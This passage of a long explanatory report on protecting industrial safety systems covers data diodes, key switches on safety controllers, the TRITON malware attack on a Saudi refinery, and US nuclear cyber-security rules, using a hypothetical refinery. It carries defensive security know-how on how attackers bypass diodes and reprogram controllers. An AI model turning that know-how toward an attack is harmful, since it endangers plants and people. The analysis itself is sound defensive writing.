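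A less risky option is to use the two directions at different times. Waterfall Security Solutions' *Technology You Can Trust* advertises a gateway that the customer can physically reverse for scheduled updates. A malicious update would still get in, but the attacker would have to wait for the gateway to be switched back before seeing any result, so a live exchange is impossible.

### Ways around the diode

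An administrator who maintains a gateway's two computers may want to see both on one screen. Connecting them to a shared management network allows this but creates a two-way route around the diode. An intruder who took over the outer computer could use that network to attack the inner one. The Fort Fox diode avoids this problem because it has no settings to manage. Most of the risk lies in the computers on either side, which Marsh End would have to manage separately.

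A second cable has the same effect and is harder to notice. It might be the compressor maker's old modem line, or a temporary link that a contractor installed during a shutdown and never removed. A contractor's connection of this kind let a worm past the firewall at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2003. Marsh End's staff have to trace the cables themselves and repeat the check after each major job.

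Even the power supply can carry a signal. The Fort Fox diode itself produces the return light that keeps the sending computer's link up. Someone who could switch the diode's power on and off from outside could make this light flash, and software on the protected side could read the flashes. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that the receiving network cannot control. Waterfall recommends connecting the two halves of its gateway to separate power grids.

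### Owl and Waterfall on paired diodes

Some vendors, including Owl Cyber Defense, sell two opposed diodes in a single case for customers who want data to flow both ways. *Data Diodes and "Unidirectional Gateways"*, an Owl sales brochure, promises "equal security" compared with any unidirectional gateway, and simpler management. Its evidence is one unnamed customer who replaced a ten-component gateway with three Owl devices. That may show that the system is simpler, but it is not a test of security.

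The brochure also quotes an objection from unnamed competitors, who argue that most attacks are in the contents of messages, so a device that forwards the contents "provides no protection". This matches the position of Owl's rival Waterfall, whose security target relies on filters to stop attacks that travel with the data. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, so their arguments need checking separately from their products.

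Owl replies that its diodes never forward TCP packets. Each half of the device runs its own connection, as in a gateway, and only the contents cross between them. Owl calls this a protocol break and adds that only a computer on the protected side can start a connection.

A protocol break stops some attacks, such as scanning the control network or exploiting a bug with a malformed packet header, because the original packets never cross. But if an attacker sends a correctly written instruction to raise the vessel's target temperature to 460 °C, on a link that permits such instructions, the outer half unpacks it, the inner half repacks it, and the controller receives 460 °C. Splitting a malicious file into pieces does not help either if software inside reassembles it. Letting only the protected side start connections is also a limited safeguard, since office computers start their own connections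 to websites and still download malware from them.

The objection is therefore right about contents, although "no protection" is an exaggeration. Owl's claim of equal security is wrong if the comparison is with a single outward diode, because a pair of diodes makes the outside an input to F. The claim is more plausible if the comparison is with a firewall. Owl describes its controls on what may cross in each direction as "inalterable". If they are, an attacker who finds a flaw cannot rewrite them over the network, as an attacker might be able to do with a firewall's rules. Owl's brochure gives no test results showing that the controls are inalterable.

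Owl's marketing claims more than the argument supports. Owl Cyber Defense's *Why Data Diodes Are Critical to Modern Critical Infrastructure Security* recommends its two-way product for remote "command and control" with "minimal risk", although an outward diode is meant to block remote commands. The brochure also dismisses unidirectional gateways as adaptations of two-way technology that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes. The WF-600 does have a lower assurance level than the best diodes, but its boards are one-way, and Waterfall Security Solutions' *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* cites a NIST definition that requires one-way hardware. Waterfall sells a remote-access module alongside its reversible gateway, so it too has customers who want inbound access.

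How much data the inward diode can carry matters more than the number of diodes. Suppose Marsh End's inward diode accepted only one production target a day, a whole number from 0 to 99, and a filter that nobody could reprogram discarded everything else. Engineers could check that all 100 values were safe. If it accepted a new target every hour, an attacker could choose among 100²⁴, or 10⁴⁸, daily sequences, including some that swing between extremes. The engineers could not check each one, but they could limit how fast the target may change and show that the process stays safe within that limit. A one-megabyte patch has 2^8,000,000 possible contents, and no simple rule separates the safe ones from the harmful ones. Marsh End would have to trust whoever wrote the patch, just as it would if an engineer carried it in on a USB drive.

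## Can a physical switch stop a safety controller from being reprogrammed?

A data diode protects one cable, so it does not stop an infected workstation inside Marsh End's control network from reprogramming the safety controller. Many safety controllers have a key switch on the front to prevent reprogramming. How well it works depends on how the manufacturer built it and whether staff keep it locked. In 2017, attackers loaded malware into safety controllers at a Saudi refinery while the key was in the programming position.

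### What each position allows

The refinery used Tricon safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Engineers write a Tricon's safety program on a workstation running software called TriStation and send it over the network. The key's position determines what the Tricon will accept. According to the industrial security firm Dragos, the PROGRAM position lets TriStation load a new program or change part of the existing one. It also lets other computers write to the program's variables, the values it works with. REMOTE allows writes to variables but no changes to the program, and STOP halts the program. In RUN, the normal operating position, the controller protects the plant and reports its measurements but is read-only.

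Manufacturers use the same switch labels differently. For example, REMOTE blocks reprogramming on a Tricon but not on a Rockwell controller. Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer* describes a key switch with Program, Run and Remote positions. In Remote, a computer on the network can change the controller's mode, so an intruder could put it into Program mode and load a new program.

### Why engineers leave the key in PROGRAM

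Schneider Electric tells customers never to leave the key switch on a Tricon safety controller in PROGRAM, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. Many do so anyway. Kfir, of the security company Radiflow, says they do it so that engineers can make changes remotely.

Titaniumaics (2018), a practitioner's blog, gives another reason. The ordinary control system often has to write values to the safety controller. For example, before testing one of Marsh End's temperature sensors, an operator might set a bypass, which makes the safety controller ignore that sensor so that the test does not shut down the refinery. The controller accepts such writes when the switch is set to PROGRAM, but not when it is set to RUN.

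REMOTE also allows bypasses, so the need for them may explain why a plant doesn't use RUN, but it does not justify PROGRAM. REMOTE is risky too, because an intruder who can write to variables might be able to bypass the sensors without changing the program. Marsh End could avoid the risks of both positions by wiring physical bypass switches to the safety controller's inputs and keeping the key in RUN.

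### Switches that software reads, and switches that break a circuit

In one design, the controller's software reads the position of the key and applies a rule:

write = request AND rule(key position)

The rule is part of the software. An attacker who can alter the software can replace it with a rule that always gives permission, and the key then has no effect. In the other design, the switch is part of the circuit that writing depends on:

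write = request AND switch closed

In the second design, an attacker who controls all the software can make unlimited requests but has no rule to replace. Only this design still works if every program is hostile.

Memory chips provide the clearest examples. Some older flash chips needed a separate 12-volt supply for erasing and writing. If a jumper disconnected that supply, software could not restore it. Many later chips have a write-protect pin instead. On some small chips, a fixed voltage on this pin makes permanent logic in the chip reject every write. On many larger flash chips, the pin locks only a register that lists the protected areas, so if no areas are listed, the pin does not protect any of the memory.

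Field transmitters, which convert a sensor's measurement into a signal for the controller, often also have a write-protect jumper or switch that blocks changes to settings such as the measuring range. Under HART, a common communication standard for these instruments, a protected transmitter can respond to a change request by returning a code indicating write-protect mode. The transmitter's software must therefore read the jumper's position. The code doesn't show whether a circuit also blocks the write, so Marsh End would have to ask the manufacturer.

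A jumper may also protect less than its owner assumes. Protection relays disconnect electrical equipment when they detect a fault. Some have an internal jumper that must be in place before the relay will act on remote commands to open or close a circuit breaker. Removing the jumper blocks those commands, but an intruder might still be able to change the current at which the relay trips.

### The attack on the Saudi refinery

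The malware is known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), compiled from public sources, identifies the victim as the Petro Rabigh refinery. The attackers entered its office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They stole administrators' passwords and broke into the refinery's remote-access system. By 29 May they had installed a back door on the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The security company FireEye linked the intrusion with high confidence to a research institute owned by the Russian government in *TRITON Attribution* (2018).

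The key's position mattered because the attackers still had to get their code into the controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the key was in program mode while the plant was operating. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric listed this among the customer's missteps, "probably most significantly". Schneider Electric had an interest in emphasising its customer's mistakes, but the Dragos report supports Kling's account of the key's position.

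Idaho National Laboratory found that operators at the refinery saw alarms indicating that the controllers were in program mode, but dismissed them because the procedures required only one acknowledgement a day. Schneider Electric recommends this kind of alarm. It is useful when the key is rarely in the PROGRAM position, but if the key is always there, the alarm looks the same on the day of an attack as on any other day.

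On 2 June, the attackers deployed an early version of the malware. Within minutes, one controller detected a fault and shut down the refinery for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure and restarted the plant, which gave the attackers two more months. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers began a shutdown that lasted ten days. An investigation after this second shutdown uncovered the malware.

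The controllers' own fault checks caused the August shutdown. Dragos explains that a Tricon has three processors that run the same program and vote on its outputs. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller removes that processor from service. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response team, found that the program code on the redundant processors had failed a validation check. The controllers responded by shutting down the process. FireEye judged with "moderate confidence" that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory describes the August shutdown as when the attackers activated the malware. Both accounts can be true, since the attackers could have run the malware deliberately without intending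 to shut down the process.

The refinery could not rely on these checks to stop the next attempt. They are designed to catch malfunctioning processors, so malware that installed itself without causing an inconsistency could have passed them.

Even a successful installation would not have damaged the refinery by itself. According to the American analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), safety systems do not control the process, so weakening one does not disrupt a process that is running normally. The attackers would also have had to disrupt the process, and Dragos adds that causing physical damage would take detailed knowledge of the plant, including any mechanical safeguards. Locking the safety controller could stop such a combined attack even if the attacker already controls the ordinary controllers.

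### What the malware could do once installed

The main technical account is *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Before loading anything, the malware checked whether the key was in PROGRAM. Once installed, it let the attackers read and change the controller's memory with the key in any position. An earlier version of the analysis, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), explicitly includes RUN, so the attackers could have altered the controller while it was in full operation.

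This shows that the Tricon's key did not physically disconnect the memory that the malware changed. The controller's software enforced the key's position, and the malware altered that software. The malware entered while the key was in PROGRAM, so it did not defeat a locked key. Once it was installed, the key's position no longer mattered, and Chemical Facility Security News's conclusion that the malware bypassed one of the main protections of a safety system is true only of this later stage.

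Turning the key to RUN after discovering the infection would therefore not have stopped the malware. The malware existed only in working memory, and CISA says that a full reset erases its changes to the controller's running software. But if the key was still in PROGRAM after the reset, the attackers could reload the malware from the workstation. Marsh End would need to take the key out of PROGRAM, reset the controller and check the safety program before relying on it. The refinery would probably have to be shut down throughout, because the controller cannot protect the vessel while it restarts.

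According to Titaniumaics, the malware left the permanent copy of the controller's built-in software untouched. A write-protect jumper on that permanent memory would have guaranteed a clean copy after a reset, but it would not have stopped the malware from running before then. A stronger design would also have to protect the memory from which the processor takes its instructions. Every controller needs some writable memory for measurements and timers, so the hardware would have to keep that memory separate and prevent the processor from executing anything stored there.

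### Would RUN have stopped it?

A physical switch can probably stop at least this version of the malware from reprogramming the controller. ICS-CERT states that the malware needed the key switch in the PROGRAM position to install itself successfully. Dragos likewise wrote that the RUN position does not permit arbitrary changes to the program and would have made manipulation substantially less likely.

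In December 2017, Dragos believed that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. By the following year, government analysts and Schneider Electric had found two while investigating it. The malware used a flaw to gain full control of the controller, but it could do so only from a program already running there, and the switch had to be set to PROGRAM to load that program.

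A different flaw might not need that first step. For example, an exploitable mistake in the code that handles ordinary network messages might let an attacker take over a controller in RUN. No public evidence shows that the TRITON attackers had such a flaw. CISA said it did not know whether a modified version of the malware, or another vulnerability, could compromise other versions of the Tricon's software.

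Keeping the key in RUN reduces the number of flaws an attacker can use. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B* (2021) describes a later vulnerability that depends on the key being in PROGRAM. The company fixed it in version 11.8.0, but a plant that kept the key in RUN would have had some protection before anyone discovered it.

The key also has an advantage over digital signatures. Newer Triconex controllers use certificates to check who is programming them. CISA warns that these certificates are stored on the programming workstation, so an attacker who controls that computer could use them to sign malicious changes. That attacker still could not turn a key in a locked cabinet. A key switch that relies on software is weaker than one that breaks a circuit, but even the weaker kind would probably have been enough at Petro Rabigh.

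### Newer attacks and the advice that followed

FireEye later found the same attackers at a second critical infrastructure facility. In 2022, the FBI warned that sophisticated attackers would probably continue to target safety systems from any manufacturer.

In 2026, attackers also removed safety functions from ordinary industrial controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other US government bodies, describes attacks on internet-connected controllers since at least March. The victims included water, energy and local government organisations. The attackers copied the controllers' programs and altered or deleted parts of them. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept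 its normal function but overrode the instructions that maintained safe limits.

On 20 March, Rockwell Automation (2026) told customers to disconnect their controllers from the public internet and put the mode switch in Run. The FBI and its partners repeated this advice and said controllers should be in the Program or Remote position only during an update, with staff returning the switch to Run immediately afterwards. A July update to the advisory warned staff to check the program before switching to Run, because doing so preserves the existing program, including any changes attackers have made.

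For controllers that offer only a software equivalent of the key, the advisory recommends enabling the programming protection in the manufacturer's configuration software. This is worth doing because it may stop an intruder who has network access but no password. However, an attacker who can compromise the controller's software could bypass this protection, just as they could bypass a key whose position is read by software. It also lacks the key's main advantage, which is that disabling the protection requires someone to be at the cabinet.

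The advisory does not report how many of the altered controllers had a physical switch, or what position each switch was in. It is good evidence that attackers reprogram controllers they can reach, but it does not measure how often a switch stops them.

### What a locked switch leaves open

Suppose Marsh End installs a safety controller with true electrical write protection covering its program, its settings and the software it runs. The controller should shut down the process at 430 °C. During an authorised update, an engineer types 480 by mistake and locks the switch. The write protection now preserves the wrong limit. Only checking the program and testing the shutdown would reveal the error.

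False measurements are another problem. If an intruder alters a temperature transmitter so that it reports 391 °C while the vessel is at 440 °C, the safety controller will run the correct program with the correct limit and take no action. Three transmitters would help if the controller acted whenever any two reported a temperature above the limit. The intruder would then have to falsify two of them, but one compromised maintenance computer might be able to change all three unless each has its own write protection.

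Finally, engineers have to unlock the switch to make legitimate changes. If Marsh End did this four times a year for six hours each time, the switch would be unlocked for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, and an attacker who made a single attempt at a random moment would have a 0.27% chance of finding it unlocked.

That figure is misleading if an attacker can wait. The four updates, if evenly spaced, would be about 91 days apart. The attackers at Petro Rabigh were in its network for at least 90 days before the August shutdown. An intruder who stayed that long at Marsh End would almost certainly be present for an update, and malware on the programming workstation could wait for one without further instructions. Shortening each update from six hours to one would barely reduce that risk.

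It is more useful to control what can reach the safety controller while the switch is open. Schneider Electric advises customers to connect programming workstations only to the safety network and to scan any USB drives before using them there. Marsh End could go further by keeping the workstation disconnected between updates. In a draft evaluation of the Tricon, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that the workstation "should not be connected" while the controller was performing safety functions. NRC's *Summary Table of Proposed Changes to Triconex Topical Report Draft SE* records a commenter's objection that the technical report under review contained no such restriction. According to slides on the NRC website, a key can make the entire Tricon read-only. Disconnection is still useful because it prevents the workstation from reprogramming the controller if someone leaves the key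 in PROGRAM. A key in RUN should still block reprogramming if someone leaves the workstation connected.

Neither measure helps during the update, when the workstation is connected and the switch is open. Before locking the switch, Marsh End's engineers should read the program back from the controller and compare it with the approved version. They should do this on a second computer that has never been connected to the programming workstation, because malware on the workstation could load one program and display another.

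## What do nuclear regulators require?

The owner of an American nuclear plant needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept its network barriers. The main rule for operating reactors is 10 CFR 73.54, which the NRC issued in 2009. It requires "high assurance" that the plant has adequately protected its computers and networks against cyber attack, but it does not prescribe diodes, switches or air gaps. Regulatory Guide 5.71 contains the NRC's advice on meeting this requirement. A plant may use another method if it can show that the method also satisfies the rule.

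"High assurance" is a lower standard than it sounds. The NRC treats it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, according to the agency's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the public draft of the guide's first revision. The rule requires plants to withstand attacks only up to the design-basis threat, the NRC's definition of the adversary a plant must be able to defeat. A 2003 order added details about cyber attacks, but the NRC keeps their substance secret, so outsiders cannot tell how capable this adversary is supposed to be. An outward-pointing diode stops inward traffic however capable the attacker is, but a plant's software defences may be strong enough to stop only the adversary the NRC has defined.

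The rule covers equipment for safety, security and emergency response. A digital device whose compromise could harm one of these functions is a critical digital asset. In 2010 the NRC's commissioners extended the rule to equipment outside the reactor systems, such as parts of the turbine plant, if its failure could affect radiological safety. Two years later, the agency objected to industry guidance that could be read as excluding test and maintenance equipment. The rule therefore covers a workstation like the one the attackers used at Petro Rabigh.

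### Five levels, with data flowing outward

The guide's example of an acceptable network has five defensive levels, one inside another. They correspond roughly to the physical areas of a nuclear site, though a network's level does not always match its location.

| Level | Corresponding area | How data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area, which holds the most important safety equipment | One way, to Level 3 |
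| 3 | Protected area, inside the security fence | One way, to Level 2 |
| 2 | Owner-controlled area | Through a device that enforces security rules, such as a firewall |
| 1 | Area accessible to the company | Through a device that enforces security rules |
| 0 | Public area | – |

Critical digital assets for safety and security belong at Level 4, as does any support equipment whose compromise would harm them. A system with several functions belongs at the level of its most important function.

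This scheme applies Biba's ordering to whole networks. If Marsh End adopted it, the safety controller would be at Level 4, the historian might be at Level 3, and the planners' copy would be at Level 2. A temperature reading would cross one diode to reach the historian and a second to reach the copy.

The guide's treatment of exceptions matters more than the number of levels. The original guide prohibited a device at a lower level from starting communication with one at a higher level, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021). In its 2022 draft, the NRC replaced this ban with a deny-by-default rule that permits exceptions, each supported by a full justification and a risk analysis. An exception might be reasonable, for instance to send a clock signal inward, but it lets the outside influence the protected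 side again, and security then depends on how well that message was analysed.

Hardware is likewise a preference. Where the design calls for one-way communication, the draft describes hardware that enforces the direction as the preferred means.

American plants have gone further than the guide requires. Sampson (2021) reported in *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* that every operating power reactor had committed to a one-way hardware device between its protected networks and any external network. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, states in its *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide 5061* that the plants completed their security programmes at the end of 2017.

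### Why a diode alone does not satisfy the NRC

The NRC states in the draft that a diode alone does not provide adequate protection under the rule. It lists four ways an attacker could bypass one: the supply chain, portable media and mobile devices, wireless connections, and physical presence. A diode on Marsh End's historian link would leave the same four paths open.

The NRC requires defence in depth, meaning several different protections arranged so that the failure of one does not compromise a safety function. As well as preventing unauthorised changes to devices, the plant must be able to detect them, limit their effects and restore normal operation. At Marsh End, engineers could do some of this by regularly comparing the safety controller's program with an approved copy and keeping a clean version ready to load.

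The protection gained from several layers of defense depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attacks in ten. If the failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. If the same stolen administrator's password opens all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. The NRC asks for diverse protections for this reason. A diode and a locked write-protect switch provide useful diversity because no password can bypass either of them.

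Updates are the hardest case because new software has to enter a network that the diode is meant to close to incoming data. The draft guide allows an update behind a diode if the plant's security measures ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way. At Marsh End, an engineer might scan the file outside the network, record its checksum, carry it across on a dedicated drive and verify the checksum before loading it.

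Both conditions are sensible, but a careful attacker could meet them. A scan for known malware does not find new malware, as the NRC acknowledges elsewhere in the draft with the example of a virus nobody has yet identified. Protecting the software's integrity during transport does not help if somebody altered it before the vendor released it, because the checksum will match the altered version. The plant then has to rely on its other defenses, such as testing the update on a spare controller first.

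The rule also applies to devices with no data connection. The NRC agrees that isolating a device this way greatly improves security, but it wants plants to protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones. Staff can still insert infected media, and a new part with a built-in radio could end the isolation without anyone noticing.

The guide recommends a walkdown to find such connections. Staff start at the critical digital asset and follow every communication cable to its end, then check the systems the asset depends on, including power, ventilation and fire suppression. If they cannot follow a cable by eye, they may test it electronically. The laboratories that certify diodes leave this work to the customer, but the rule makes it part of a programme that the NRC inspects.

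Plants can also isolate devices from others at the same level. The guide suggests, for example, using analogue signals at strategic points. A temperature transmitter might represent 0–500 °C as a current of 4–20 milliamps, so that 391 °C becomes about 16.5 milliamps. An attacker who controls the transmitter can send a false temperature, but the safety controller treats the current only as a temperature, so the attacker cannot use it to deliver a program.

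Some ordinary security measures would make a reactor less safe. For example, if antivirus software slowed a safety controller's response, the plant would, under the guide, leave it out and protect the controller by other means. This is another reason nuclear plants depend so heavily on the protections around their older devices.

### Keeping safety systems independent

All of Level 4 lies behind the same barrier, but its systems are not equally important. Separate rules, based on the engineering standard IEEE 603, protect a reactor's safety systems from the rest of the plant. They require that a failure in another system not stop a safety system from doing its job.

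These requirements are meant to ensure reliability. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review*, explain that the related NRC guide covers undesirable behaviour by connected systems and accidental access to the safety system, neither of which necessarily involves a malicious person. If a faulty computer at Marsh End flooded the network with meaningless messages, an independent safety controller would discard them and still shut the process down at its limit. That would not prove the controller secure, since it might still accept a well-formed command to replace its program.

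A one-way link out of the safety system serves both safety and security, because it blocks meaningless messages and malicious commands. But the NRC examines the two separately. Its licensing staff review the safety of a new digital system before the plant installs it, while inspectors usually evaluate its cyber security afterwards. Lee and colleagues warn that a plant that leaves security until after the design may have to add external protection, or even redesign the system and apply again.

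### Should the NRC have made the hardware compulsory?

In March 2021 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts that advises the NRC's commissioners, asked them to have staff ensure, during design reviews, that systems of high safety significance communicate with less important ones only through one-way hardware. The highly significant systems include the reactor protection system, which shuts down a reactor as Marsh End's safety controller shuts down the refinery.

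The committee argued that security software protects only against attacks that somebody has already observed. Control systems also cannot easily run such software, because it would disrupt their operation and need constant upgrades, each of which might introduce malware. As evidence that software barriers fail, the committee cited a reported attempt to poison a Florida city's water, the 2020 intrusion into American government networks, and a back door in a widely used firewall. None of these happened at a nuclear plant, but the firewall is still a good example because customers had bought it to serve as the barrier.

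The committee also complained that the NRC may not examine a plant's cyber security until the manufacturer is ready to build the control system. Adding a one-way link at that stage could require a licence amendment, causing delay and extra cost. The committee noted that the designers of two reactors, NuScale and the APR-1400, had already adopted one-way hardware, which suggests that the requirement was practical.

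NRC staff objected that guidance for their own reviewers could not impose a design. The committee replied that applicants could still choose the device.

The chairman ordered a review, and a team of NRC staff led by Sampson rejected the mandate. They argued mainly that setting goals in the regulations and letting plants choose the methods had worked well. They also argued that a compulsory diode would add a burden, and that future reactors with unusual designs might need exemptions from it. The team concluded that "mandating hardware would not increase the level of cyber security protection."

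That conclusion is convincing for existing plants' links to external networks, where every operator had already promised to install the hardware. It is less convincing for the links that most concerned the committee, those between more and less important systems inside a plant, because the operators' promise does not cover them. No such promise exists for reactors that have not been designed yet. The team's memorandum does not compare the outcomes of attacks with and without the hardware.

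The team recommended an incentive to use one-way links. Reactor designers have to consider common-cause failure, in which the same hidden software error disables several supposedly redundant systems at once. Under its proposal, if a safety system connects to less important systems only through outbound one-way links, reviewers can exclude failures in those systems from the common-cause assessment. A designer who chooses two-way links has to analyse their hazards.

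The dispute ended with a modest change to Regulatory Guide 5.71. Gavrilas (2023) told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the NRC had published the revised version on 3 February 2023. The revision adds a reference to the guide on safety-system computers and discusses how an applicant could use the two guides together to meet cyber security requirements through design.

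### What inspectors find

When a rule sets a goal, its effectiveness depends on how well regulators check whether plants meet it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) describes how these checks work at the country's 55 operating plants, which have 94 reactors in total.

Only one of the 55 wrote its security plan from Regulatory Guide 5.71. The other 54 used NEI 08-09, a 2010 industry template that the NRC accepts. Both documents list 147 security controls, from access rights and the handling of USB drives to staff training. Under the NRC's guide, a plant can replace many of the technical controls with an equivalent measure, or show that the attack path in question does not exist. This gives plants a practical reason to isolate equipment physically, because a plant does not have to explain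 how it secures wireless connections to a controller that has no radio.

Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 performance deficiencies in 73 of the controls. The auditors counted 109 initial requests for information, the letters that begin an inspection, which works out to about three deficiencies per inspection. Inspectors had more findings in cyber security than in any other part of nuclear security in that period, although the number has fallen since 2022.

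The audit counts missing paperwork and open connections together, so the 339 deficiencies do not show how many ways in attackers had. It also does not report how many deficiencies involved one-way devices. Some plants blamed the deficiencies on unclear guidance and on inspectors who interpreted it differently. The auditors saw such a disagreement when they accompanied an inspection. They traced the problem to the two documents, which list the controls but give little detail on how fully to apply each one or how to judge the result.

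The NRC is also inspecting less often. It inspected each plant every two years from 2022 to 2025 and will do so every three years from 2026, which reduces the number of inspections from 27 to 19 a year. Each team used to have two NRC inspectors and two contractors, and now has two inspectors and one contractor. The number of places on inspection teams therefore falls from 108 to 57 a year.

For a single plant, the longer interval matters most if something changes between visits. If a contractor added a connection at a random moment, the next inspection would come an average of 18 months later instead of 12, and up to three years later instead of two. The inspectors might still miss it, because they have about a week on site and examine only a sample of systems.

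Inspectors' limited experience is another constraint. The NRC has 24 qualified cyber security inspectors, who average about three years in the role, and eight have less than one. The NRC's contractor was supposed to offer training every quarter, but the agency never requested the sessions because of scheduling problems.

The inspector general still judged the programme "fundamentally robust" and able to adapt to new threats. The auditors used "robust" to mean that it had qualified inspectors, effective processes and sufficient resources. They did not test whether an attacker could get into a plant, so the audit is better evidence about the NRC's administration than about the strength of the barriers.

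### Starting from the consequences

The NRC has written an alternative rule for new reactors, 10 CFR 73.110, to accompany Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that it completed in March 2026. Operators following the new rule start by assessing what harm an attack could do, whereas the older approach starts with a list of critical digital assets and protects each one.

Sandia describes this change as part of a longer shift in nuclear cyber security, which first focused on assets, then on the functions those assets perform, and is now moving towards security by design. Under security by design, engineers try to remove the danger while designing the plant.

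The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to the new rule, covers two main consequences of a cyber attack, radiological sabotage and physical intrusion. An attack might help people break in by disabling alarms or locks. The draft's three tiers of analysis cover scenarios for the whole facility, then the systems involved, and then the technical steps an attacker would have to take.

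In the first tier, Marsh End might assess whether an attacker who controlled every computer could burst the pressure vessel. If a mechanical relief valve opened at a fixed pressure and could always vent enough gas, the attacker could not burst the vessel, and the safety controller would need less protection. If the valve were too small, Marsh End would use the second tier to identify the systems the attacker needed, which are the cooling controls and the safety controller. It would use the third to list the steps for taking them over, such as reaching the programming workstation and waiting for someone to turn the key. Marsh End could then choose a measure to interrupt that sequence. A diode or a locked switch might be the best choice, but neither the rule nor the guide requires one.

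The case for this approach rests largely on reactors unlike today's. Sampson described the current arrangement as a virtual "security fence", which works because safety, security and emergency functions are all on one site. Some advanced designs may operate remotely or autonomously. A remote operator has to send commands inward, which an outward diode blocks. Part of the fence would then have to become a logical boundary, which uses encryption, passwords and filtering software to control which messages are accepted. Wireless sensors also need a logical boundary because they have no cable on which to install a diode.

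Another argument is that requirements should be proportionate to the possible harm. Some small reactors may be unable to release a dangerous amount of radiation even if every control system malfunctions, because natural circulation cools the fuel or the core holds too little heat. Applying 147 controls to each device in such a plant would cost money and make the public little safer. These physical limits also protect better than a diode, because they work whichever path an attacker takes.

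But the analysis covers only the scenarios on its list. Safety engineers are used to faults that occur by chance, so they may overlook an attacker who causes several at once at the worst moment. At Marsh End, they might show that the vessel survives any single failed valve but never consider one valve closing while another opens and the temperature display stays frozen. A diode can block an attack that nobody anticipated.

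A logical boundary also relies on software, a weakness it shares with firewalls. A reactor without staff on site is harder to protect because nobody is there to turn a key, notice an unfamiliar cable or shut the plant down by hand.

Oversight may be the most immediate problem. A plant and an inspector can check together whether a link is physically one-way, but they need far more judgement to assess an argument that no credible attack leads to a release. The 2026 audit found that inspectors and plants already disagree about controls from a published list, and many of the inspectors are new.

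A reactor can be operated remotely without allowing remote access to all of its systems. An operator in another city could adjust the reactor's power through a well-defended two-way link to the ordinary control system, while the reactor protection system sent data out through a diode and accepted no commands from any network. If an intruder took over the remote link, the protection system would still shut the reactor down when it reached its limits. Someone would have to travel to the site to change those limits or load a new safety program. This is inconvenient for a company hoping to run many small reactors from one control room, but it keeps the strongest barrier around the equipment that most needs protection.

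Part 53 also partly addresses the safeguards committee's complaint about timing. It requires applicants to consider safety and security together while designing the plant and, where possible, to resolve security problems through the design.

### The proposals of June 2026

The new approach was at first meant for plants licensed under Part 53, the new type of licence, as the title of an earlier version of the NRC's guide, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, indicates. The June draft would open it to holders of older types of licence too. As worded, that includes the reactors now operating, whose owners could move from a plan built around critical digital assets to one built around consequences. These owners have already paid for their diodes, so they may have little reason to remove them. The change could matter more when a diode wears out or when a plant wants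 a new remote service.

The draft is part of a larger revision of nuclear security rules. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its inspections and security requirements, and the agency published a proposed rule in response (NRC, 2026). The rule would replace some prescriptive security requirements, including some on cyber security, with goals that plants could meet in different ways. The agency estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. These figures cover the whole proposal, including changes on drug testing, worker fatigue and spent fuel storage, so they do not show what plants would save on cyber security.

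The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) also includes DG-5085, a second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. Public comment on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026. Part 53 lets a plant choose between the older rule and the new one.

### Other countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) numbers its levels in the opposite order, with Level 1 as the most protected. Its 2011 manual *Computer Security at Nuclear Facilities*, which it has since replaced, recommended that no network data, including acknowledgements, enter Level 1 from a less protected level. At Level 2 it allowed necessary acknowledgements to travel inward. The two rules differ in the same way as a diode and the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, and the stronger guarantee is reserved for the systems where sabotage would do the most harm. IAEA guidance does not bind governments, which decide how much of it to put into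 law.

IEC 62645, an international standard for nuclear control systems, defines three security degrees, S1 to S3, with S1 the highest. As in the American guide, a system's importance to safety largely determines its degree, and higher degrees have stricter requirements.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies more on outcomes. Its security assessment principles describe what a site must achieve, and the operator must show that its arrangements achieve it. A British operator can offer a diode as part of its case, much as an American one could under 10 CFR 73.110, and the regulator then judges whether the rest of the case is sound.

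## How has malicious software reached networks that were cut off?

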